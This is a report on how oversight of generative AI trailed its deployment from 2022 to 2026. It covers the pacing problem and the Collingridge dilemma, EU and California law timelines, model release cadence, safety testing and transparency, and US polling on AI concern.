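# Why oversight of generative AI lagged behind its deployment, and how the public, developers and governments responded

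## What does it mean to say that oversight lagged behind deployment?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022 and that helped bring generative AI to more than a billion people. A chatbot runs on a model, a very large mathematical system that a company has fitted to huge amounts of data. The same model can also run inside a search engine or a programmer's tools. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it no longer is.

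Developers are the companies that train and release these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Policymakers are the legislators and officials who write and apply rules. The public both uses the products and elects the policymakers, and these roles can conflict, since someone may rely on a chatbot at work and still want the government to restrain the company behind it. *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's survey of options for governing generative AI, points out that expertise about the technology is mostly in private companies, so governments often lack the people to design and enforce rules.

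Deployment means making a model available for use, whether by the public, customers or the developer's own staff. A safeguard is a measure that a developer builds into or around a model to prevent harm, such as training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Oversight is a check on developers by somebody else, such as a regulator, a court or an outside evaluator. A company that tests its own model is doing safety work, but this isn't oversight, however thorough the testing is.

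"Oversight lagged behind deployment" can mean simply that oversight came later, or that it came too late. The first is true of most inventions. Karanai Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, treats it as normal for rules to trail a new technology, partly because regulators deliberately wait until they understand it, and sees a problem only when the delay becomes unreasonable. Some writers would reject the second claim altogether. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks hurried technology law is the greater danger. To settle this disagreement, people first need to specify which activity was late and by what measure.

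### Three clocks

Model release is the fastest of the activities involved, and the others have to keep up with it. Leading developers replace or upgrade their models within months. Outsiders can be late to learn of a deployment because developers use new models inside the company before selling them. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) calls this kind of delay observational lag, the time it takes for deployment and its effects to become reliably visible. The paper is about robots, but its definitions apply fairly well here. For a frontier model, a reasonable measure would be the number of weeks between its first use inside the company and its first examination by an outside body. Some legislators have begun to address that delay. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that three members of the US Congress published in December 2026, would have government evaluators test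 models before internal as well as external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Safety work inside companies can also lag behind deployment. Developers test models and build safeguards, and many publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. This work lags when a model goes into use before its developer has finished the tests or built the safeguards that the framework calls for. It also lags when a developer learns that a product already on sale is causing harm and takes months to fix it. To measure either delay, an observer needs to know when people began using the model and when the protection worked. Counts of safety staff or published research would not reveal these delays.

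Companies can also promise to let others check this work. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed an accord on AI safety. Its steps include stronger internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but it is a voluntary commitment, meaning a company's public promise that no law enforces. All six companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, and accepted dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will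 hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Independent evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test models or inspect a developer's safety practices, had examined some models well before then.

Law is the slowest form of oversight, and people judge its delay differently because they use different dates: when somebody proposes a rule, when a legislature passes it, when it starts to apply, or when an authority first enforces it. Judged by its proposal date, the European Union's AI Act looks early, because the European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. But the proposal dealt with systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, as Tekla Emborg recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023). For a model like GPT-4, it was therefore already out of date when the negotiations reached their last weeks. The finished Act applies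 in stages, some of which run to 2028.

Liu proposes that the lag ends when a response changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme of adjustment, or delivers material support to the people affected. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. By that standard, the September accord did not end the legal lag, and neither did two draft bills in Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June 2026 under which federal law would override state laws on the same subject, which is known as preemption. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also give AI companies a duty of care. Passing a bill would not always end the lag immediately, since most of the SAFE AI Act's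 measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Liu's rule is generous in that opening a review stops the clock, even if the review comes to nothing. A stricter rule would keep the clock running until there was an enforceable obligation. Liu also adds a useful check on coverage, because a government may respond promptly to the deployments it knows about and still be far behind if it knows about only a small share of them.

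Nor does "the law is behind" describe a single condition. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, a study that ranges from railways to in vitro fertilisation, separates four:

- **No special rule exists where one may be needed.** For generative AI, an example would be the absence of any duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release.
- **Existing rules are uncertain.** Lawyers may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is a "product" for which its maker is liable.
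- **Existing rules cover too much or too little.** The 2021 draft of the AI Act covered too little.
- **A rule rests on a premise that is no longer true.** A bank procedure that accepts a customer's voice as proof of identity makes less sense once software can imitate the voice.

Courts can resolve legal uncertainty, and regulators can withdraw obsolete rules, without a general AI statute. A country without one may therefore still have a lot of law that applies to AI, and how far its oversight lags depends on which of these failings is meant.

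### Concern, attention, salience and pressure

Public opinion could in principle speed up oversight. This report distinguishes four terms that people often use interchangeably. Concern is what people say in surveys worries them about AI. Attention is how much people and the media search for, read about or discuss AI risk unprompted. Salience is how high the issue ranks among everything a voter cares about. Pressure is what people do to make inaction damaging for a company or a politician, such as voting, suing, protesting or taking their business elsewhere.

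Suppose a schoolteacher who plans her lessons with a chatbot tells a pollster that AI worries her and that the government should require safety tests before companies release new models. She means both answers, but she does not think about the matter again for a month. At the next election she chooses between the candidates on rents and hospital waiting times, without finding out where either stands on AI, and she keeps paying for the chatbot because it saves her an hour a night. The survey has recorded her concern and her support for regulation, but neither her member of parliament nor the developer loses anything by ignoring them.

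Pressure does not require a majority. One family with a lawyer can impose costs on a developer that a million worried survey respondents do not. Pressure can also concern something other than safeguards. Rugaber and colleagues describe the September meeting at the White House as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and in the same report mention grassroots, bipartisan opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers on which the models run. Residents who delay a building permit are putting pressure on the industry, but they may want cheaper electricity or a quieter road, and a company could fully meet those demands without changing how it tests a model.

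### The Collingridge dilemma

Scholars were asking why societies find new technologies so hard to govern long before ChatGPT. David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston in England, gave the best-known answer in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. His own short version, reproduced in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them and be able to change the technology. In the early years, people can change it easily but don't have that knowledge. By the time they do, other technologies depend on it and would have to change too. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it was still simple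 to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Those harms are now obvious, but changing how people design and use cars has become very hard.

The dilemma applies more to some generative AI models than to others. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can modify or withdraw it in an afternoon, far more easily than a car maker can correct its cars. But changing course becomes harder as businesses build on the model, schools and offices form habits around it, and investors put money into it. Open models are harder to correct because anyone can download them and run them privately. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center notes that once these models are released, companies and governments can do little to control their effects.

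Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised choosing technologies and policies that people can correct quickly and cheaply when they turn out to be mistaken, and keeping several technical options open so that society does not depend on one. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with these remedies. Croy did engage with them, and objected that the ability to correct mistakes costs money. How much to spend on it depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could know at the start. For example, nobody could have budgeted for smog monitoring in 1908 if smog was unforeseeable then.

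Croy responds to this problem by denying that early ignorance is total. The consequences of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908, and most technologies allow some prediction. Generative AI seems to have been partly predictable too. By March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, thousands of people from industry and universities had signed an open letter asking for a moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4. The letter is evidence that people had specific fears early, but it doesn't show whether they feared the right things, which a legislator in 2023 would have needed to know.

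### The pacing problem

The American legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote about speed, rather than knowledge as Collingridge had. His chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) argued that technology was accelerating while the law was, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures gridlocked, regulation ossified and courts very slow. This mismatch is known as the pacing problem. Marchant expected some problems to fall under increasingly obsolete rules and others to escape meaningful oversight. In the introduction to the book containing the chapter, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Andrew Askland adds that a rule often describes a technology as it was at one moment, even though the technology is already changing. The early version of the AI Act is a fair example of this.

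The two ideas call for different remedies, though they are easy to conflate. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses both to describe generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after wide deployment. If the problem is slow procedure, faster procedure should help, so Emborg favoured letting the European Commission revise the AI Act's list of high-risk uses without a full new law. She thought Europe should also consider ways to slow development or deployment. Legislating faster may only produce the wrong rule sooner, however, if the problem is ignorance.

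The pacing problem also has critics. *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) traces part of the worry to technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only react. Bennett Moses objects to the image of a race because it treats law and technology as two objects whose progress one could measure, but she accepts that new technologies create legal problems. Her caution also applies to comparing the timing of deployment and oversight, since people in companies decide when to release a product and legislators decide whether to leave a bill in committee.

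### Chronology, November 2022 to December 2026

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** An open letter calls for a moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4.
- **July 2023:** Seven US companies make voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House.
- **October 2023:** President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **May 2024:** The Council of Europe adopts what the Stanford Cyber Policy Center calls the first international AI treaty.
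- **August 2024:** The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **September 2025:** California enacts a law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.
- **June 2026:** A bipartisan House draft proposes three years of preemption of state AI laws.
- **September 2026:** A Senate draft proposes a federal power to block unsafe models.
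- **29 September 2026:** Trump and the leaders of six companies sign a voluntary accord on AI safety.
- **3 December 2026:** Trump's AI task force and the companies set an end-of-month deadline for hiring safety auditors, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) records.

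## How wide has the gap been?

ChatGPT's weekly users grew about twelvefold in three years. OpenAI announced 100 million in November 2023, and its consumer product lead, Adam Fry, reported 1.2 billion in November 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. ITdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users* gives 700 million for August 2025 and 900 million for February 2026. Most users have the free version, but the number who pay is also rising quickly. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report citing Bloomberg, gives more than 100 million paying users in December 2026, up from about 60 million individual and business subscribers in February.

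These are OpenAI's own counts, and they are probably too high. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI acknowledged that a person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Double counting affects the total more than the growth rate, as long as the share of duplicates stays about the same. But the figures cover only ChatGPT and exclude users of rival products. OpenAI passed one billion active users in July 2026, later than it had expected, and CTV News links the delay to competition from those rivals.

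### How often developers release models

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) measured the average gap between flagship text model releases from seven developers. It was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Much of that fall happened because more companies were releasing models. Individual companies have sped up less, though still a lot. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Segreto also thinks part of the change is a one-time shift, because developers stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began selling smaller updates.

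A new AI model can be a small update, as Google's releases in autumn 2026 show. Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put it one point above the previous Gemini model on a general index of ability, at about 17% less cost per task. Customers may well care about that, but it is much less clear that a safety regulator would need to repeat its review. A few months earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that Google released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days, while the flagship model it had promised for June was still unreleased in September.

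The number of releases depends heavily on what is counted as a release. Segreto's list has 67 since March 2023. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists 375 from only four companies, though it goes back to 2018 and includes many minor versions.

A stricter count, more useful for comparison with the law, includes only the models that outscored all earlier ones when they came out. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a dated table of scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By that measure, GPT-4 and nine later models set records between March 2023 and the start of August 2025, or about one every three months. Eight more did so in the following twelve months, or about one every six weeks. Four of the eighteen beat the previous record by less than a point, which is well within the index's margin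 of error, so some of them may be ties. Without those four, the pace still quickens, from eight records in 29 months to six in twelve.

The gains have not become trivial either. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for models without this ability was 6 points a year.

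### The EU's 51 months

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years later, on 2 August 2025. In that time, ChatGPT launched and grew to 700 million weekly users.

But the 51-month figure depends on the start and end dates chosen. The 2021 proposal had no duties for general-purpose models, so it seems an odd starting point for timing them. The European Parliament adopted a position that included those duties in June 2023, and from that date the delay is about 26 months. The end date could arguably be 2 August 2026, when the European Commission could first enforce the rules on the most advanced models, a year after developers had to start complying. The table below gives the delay under several choices of dates for the EU, and for California, which is discussed next. Its last column counts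 the record-setting models on Epoch's index in each period, starting with GPT-4.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Months | Record-setting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | General-purpose duties apply, August 2025 | 51 | 10 |
| EU: ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | General-purpose duties apply, August 2025 | 32 | 10 |
| EU: Parliament's position, June 2023 | General-purpose duties apply, August 2025 | 26 | 9 |
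| EU: Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | Commission can enforce them, August 2026 | 63 | 18 |
| California: first frontier bill, February 2024 | Second bill's duties apply, January 2026 | 23 | 13 |
| California: second bill, January 2025 | Its duties apply, January 2026 | 12 | 7 |
| California: second bill gains its transparency duties, July 2025 | Its duties apply, January 2026 | 6 | 4 |

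Even 63 months understates the gap for some models. Those on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). By then, developers will have replaced many of them. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, so people who used it there never benefited from the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* runs to August 2028 for other parts of the Act.

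The Act defines a very powerful model as one that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and gives its developer extra duties, such as notifying the Commission and managing serious risks. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level, including one still in training. The number is rough because many developers do not publish how much computing they use. Epoch often estimated it from a model's test scores instead, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models whose computing was known. Epoch labels ten of its 33 estimates speculative, and it could not rule out another 22 models that it thought were probably below the line. The total could therefore be anywhere from 23 to 55.

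The Commission's workload is growing on any of these counts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, also from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the same threshold by the end of 2028. If the Commission's staff does not grow with the number of models, it could fall behind even if it meets every date on its timetable.

### California's year, or two

California was quicker. Its Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, was introduced in January 2025, became law that September and took effect on 1 January 2026. Seven models set records on Epoch's index in those twelve months.

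Here too, the length of the delay depends on the start date. The delay was six months if counted from July 2025, when the bill gained its main transparency duties. But the same state senator, Scott Wiener, had introduced a more demanding frontier bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed that September. If both bills were attempts to solve one problem, the delay was 23 months. The longer figure seems fairer for comparing governments because it includes the failed attempt, while the shorter one is better for judging how fast a legislature can act once it agrees on a text.

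A single figure for the delay also leaves out reversals. Executive Order 14110, which directed the US government to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results, lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it. If the lag is measured to the first federal action on frontier models, it ended in 2023, but four years after ChatGPT's release Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to test such models for dangerous capabilities.

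### How much effort goes into safety

Estimates of safety's share of AI research range from about 2% to about 12%, mostly because they count different things. The low figure comes from *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University. It compared safety papers with all AI research, including fields such as medical imaging and robotics that have little to do with chatbots. The number of safety papers grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, but from a small base.

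Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and colleagues studied a narrower field in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), covering only generative AI papers from five leading companies and six American universities. Of 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, they classed 1,178, or about 12.5%, as work on safety and reliability, which covers alignment (getting models to do what people intend), testing and bias. Yet only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as misinformation, persuasion, and medical or financial uses. People can therefore accurately cite 2% or 4% as evidence of neglect, or 12.5% as evidence of effort.

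Staff numbers also depend on what counts as safety work. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety worldwide and about 500 on related non-technical work. These figures cover a fairly specific field, much of it concerned with extreme risks. The total would be much larger if it included everyone who filters abusive requests, protects models from theft or checks chatbots for bias.

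The evidence on computing power is weaker. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to keeping future, much more capable systems under control. This was a promise about the future, though people often repeat the 20% as if it described the company's safety budget. The amount was also fixed, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power as the company bought more chips.

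Safety spending is hard to measure because it is unclear which costs to include. The same training that teaches a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request can also make it more helpful and pleasant to use, so a company could reasonably count the cost as safety or product development. Estimates based on charitable grants avoid this problem, but they leave out what developers pay their own staff.

### Testing time and published documents

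Testing time is a better measure of the lag than any of these shares, because it shows whether the safety work could have been ready by release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, which left about seven months for tests and safeguards. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week to test o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A GPT-4 tester told the paper that some of that model's dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing.

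This evidence covers only one company, and shorter testing is not always worse. OpenAI said that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and automated tests can finish in an afternoon what once took a team weeks. But automation helps least with the kind of problem the GPT-4 tester described, which people find because they have had time to try unexpected things.

Segreto's release intervals point to the same difficulty. If a thorough examination takes two months, a developer that releases a model every 29 or 35 days has to test several models at once, begin long before training ends, or rely on what it learned from the previous version. Relying on the previous version is reasonable for an update like Gemini 4 Neon, but riskier when a new model can do things the old one could not.

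Outsiders can check some of this work in the system card or model card, where developers usually describe a model's tests and known risks. These documents are often incomplete and sometimes late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. That summer the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the open letter of March 2023, graded seven developers and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm.

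Developers also seem to have become less open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall came from harder questions and the addition of companies that disclose little, so the two averages are not strictly comparable, but 40 is still a low score.

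Developers disclose even less about the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing or coding with limited supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 agents and found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers may have run tests without disclosing them, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

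### What these measures miss

Counting only new AI laws makes the legal gap look wider than it was, because regulators also used existing law. On 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used the EU's general privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI under consumer protection law by July 2023. Under Liu's rule, a formal review is enough to end the lag, so the lag was about four months in Italy and less than eight in the United States. The EU's figure of 63 months differs from these only because it uses a different measure.

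Existing law also changed what companies did. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that developers delayed or withheld 11% of their releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. It examined 68 such cases and tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56. The biggest obstacle it identified was data protection law, which the EU had passed before ChatGPT existed. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, although the Act's duties for general-purpose AI covered only the last ten months of the data and were not yet enforceable.

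That is a serious objection to the claim that companies were operating in a legal vacuum, but it does much less to address the worry about dangerous capabilities. A privacy regulator can ask where the training data came from, and a court can order compensation after an injury, but neither is responsible for checking before release whether a model can help someone make a weapon. In Bennett Moses's terms, ordinary law reduced the uncertainty about some harms and left others with no special rule.

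Counting papers also misses safety work that companies never publish, sometimes for commercial reasons and sometimes because the details would help an attacker. Published shares will therefore understate what developers do. They can also mislead in the other direction, since a company may publish a paper on a safeguard and never build that safeguard into a product.

The gap is hard to measure mainly because no one has established how much oversight would be enough. Counts of regulations are easy to collect, but they give a useless rule the same weight as an excellent one. Stanford's AI Index for 2025, for example, reported that US federal agencies introduced 59 AI-related regulations in 2024, up from 25 the year before. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues in *Measuring Regulatory Performance* (2012) that evaluators should check whether companies comply with the rules and, above all,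 whether the original problem gets smaller.

Researchers could track some harms, such as fraud that uses cloned voices or injuries linked to chatbots, per million hours of use. This works badly for rare disasters, because a year without one is likely whether the safeguards are good or merely untested. Banking has a partial solution in international rules that set a minimum amount of capital banks must hold against their risks. An examiner can check whether a bank has it. The minimum may be wrong, as it was before the 2008 financial crisis, but people can at least debate what it should be. AI has no agreed equivalent, such as a minimum share of new models that outsiders must examine before anyone uses them.

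A delay of zero months is not obviously the right target either, given Collingridge's point that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center also expects enforcement to matter at least as much as legislation. A government that passed a law in six months would show a short delay in the table above even if it hired nobody to enforce it.

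## How have public concern and attention changed since 2022?

Americans worry more about AI than they did when ChatGPT was released, but in the longest-running series of polls nearly all of the increase happened between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults six times whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. The share was 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 52% by early August 2023. It has barely changed since, with 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 people.

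The latest sample has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small changes after 2023 may be chance. Concern has risen 15 points since 2021 but not since 2023, so the trend someone reports depends on the year they start from. For the history of oversight, the early date of the jump matters more than the lack of change since, because half of American adults were already more worried than excited two years before California passed its law on frontier developers.

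Concern also changed within each party, even though the total held steady. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021, but the share of Republicans who felt more concerned than excited fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, while Democrats' concern kept growing. By June 2025 the two parties were nearly equal, at 50% and 51%.

### Polls that dipped before they rose

Gallup, another American pollster, found a less steady trend in its surveys with Bentley University, which ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

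Pew's and Gallup's results can both be right because Pew asks how people feel about AI, while Gallup asks whether it does more harm or good. A person who finds a chatbot useful at work may stop saying AI does more harm than good but still feel uneasy about where it is heading. Gallup's middle answer is also more popular, with 52% saying in 2026 that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, compared with 37% who gave Pew the equivalent answer. With so many people in the middle, a small change in mood can move many of them into or out of the "more harm" group.

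If familiarity explains the improvement, it did so only among older people. The share of adults aged 18 to 29 who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Young adults were 10 points less negative than the public as a whole in 2023 and are now 8 points more negative, although many of them have started using the technology. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar age pattern in an online survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Asked how risky AI would be for society on a five-point scale, 57% of those aged 18 to 25 chose one of the top two points, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over.

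A shorter series from Quinnipiac University in Connecticut shows concern rising steeply. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether AI "will do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share answering "more good" fell from 38% to 34%, and the share with no answer fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the new concern therefore probably came from people who had not had an opinion before, though the poll can't confirm this because it interviews different people each time.

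Research!America, which campaigns for medical research, asks people whether AI has tremendous potential to bring advances that will improve their lives or poses significant risks to their quality of life through "potential job loss, loss of privacy, or abuse of data". According to Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026), the share choosing risk rose from about 33% to 49%, and the share choosing benefit fell from about 52% to 43%. The chart dates the first reading to 2020, but a source note dates it to August 2023, so the change could be a slow drift over more than five years or a fairly quick shift since ChatGPT's release.

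| Pollster | Answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good, ages 18 to 29 | 30% (2023), 27% (2024), 36% (2025), 47% (2026) |
| Gallup | AI will reduce US jobs over ten years | 75% (2023), 75% (2024), 73% (2025), 79% (2026) |
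| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI is likely to reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 24% (May 2023), 21% (April 2025), 30% (March 2026) |
| Research!America | AI poses significant risks to my quality of life | about 33% (2020 or 2023), 49% (2026) |

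Public confidence that the federal government can regulate AI properly has changed very little in Fox News polls, from 39% in 2023 to 36% in January 2026 (Draeger, 2026). YouGov's online polls are a good guide to opinion in early 2026 but a poor guide to how it has changed. In a February poll for *The Economist*, 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States. When YouGov (2026) put a similar question to 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, 64% expected a decrease. In the same spring survey, 46% expected AI's effects on society to be negative and 31% expected them to be positive.

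### Autumn 2026

Three polls from late September and early October 2026 produced striking headlines. For one of them, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding this view. A quarter thought the pace about right, and 8% too slow.

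Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed two days later and found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of those polled, 30% wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Most respondents (86%) supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

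The third poll, reported in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came from Navigator Research, which also publishes advice on political messaging. Among respondents, 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was 6 points higher than in December 2025, and majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents favored it.

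The September polls do not show that public alarm rose sharply that month. Quinnipiac has no earlier result for the survival question, and the AP-NORC figure is only 5 points above the 59% who told Fox News in January that AI was moving too quickly. That gap could easily be a difference between the two pollsters. The best test is the question Quinnipiac asked in both March and September. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, slightly fewer than the 55% in March.

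On this evidence, concern was already high before the autumn and rose little during it. Demand for regulation rose, but only by 6 points over ten months. Navigator also measured how many people wanted politicians to treat AI as a priority, and this changed most sharply.

### Which worries grew

Worry about jobs has grown. As the table shows, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points in less than a year in Quinnipiac's surveys, and worry reached a new high on Gallup's question about the next ten years. Pew Research Center also found growing worry over job losses.

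People are more pessimistic about the labour market than about their own jobs, but personal worry has grown too. In March 2026, 30% of workers told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier, while 48% were not concerned at all. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that worry about technology in general rose similarly in Gallup's polling, by seven points in a year to 27%.

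Quinnipiac's question about education is the closest repeated measure of public concern about AI and children. The share of respondents who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. The share who thought so about daily life rose by almost the same amount, so the change may reflect worsening views of AI in general more than specific concern about schools.

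It is harder to establish whether fear of extinction or loss of control has grown. The fear predates 2026. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity's future. Quinnipiac's 73% is higher, but it includes people who are "somewhat concerned" about a potential threat, and many people would accept that description without believing that AI could threaten humanity's future. The 73% also does not show that most Americans are very worried about machines escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing it.

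Electricity prices became part of the debate as companies built more data centres. A Politico poll that Draeger describes found 29% most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses. The poll also asked about data centres and energy bills, and if those questions came first, they may have prompted people to think about power costs. In a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026, only 14% expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs, and 49% opposed new data centres in their area while 21% were in favour (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). Each result comes from a single point in time, so they show that the worry is common but not how fast it grew.

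Navigator ranked worries about AI by asking people to choose two groups of them. Safety and security came first with 44%, followed by the economy and society with 35% each. The safety group combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so someone annoyed by scam calls and someone afraid of extinction would both have chosen it. The society group combined fake content, dependence on AI and students failing to learn skills. The ranking shows that safety matters to voters, but not whether they want tests for dangerous capabilities or better fraud protection.

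### Outside the United States

Concern also jumped outside the United States in 2023. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 31 countries that year and found that 52% of adults felt nervous about products and services that use AI, about 13 points more than in its previous round. The increase was close to the one Pew found in the United States, although Ipsos asked a different question.

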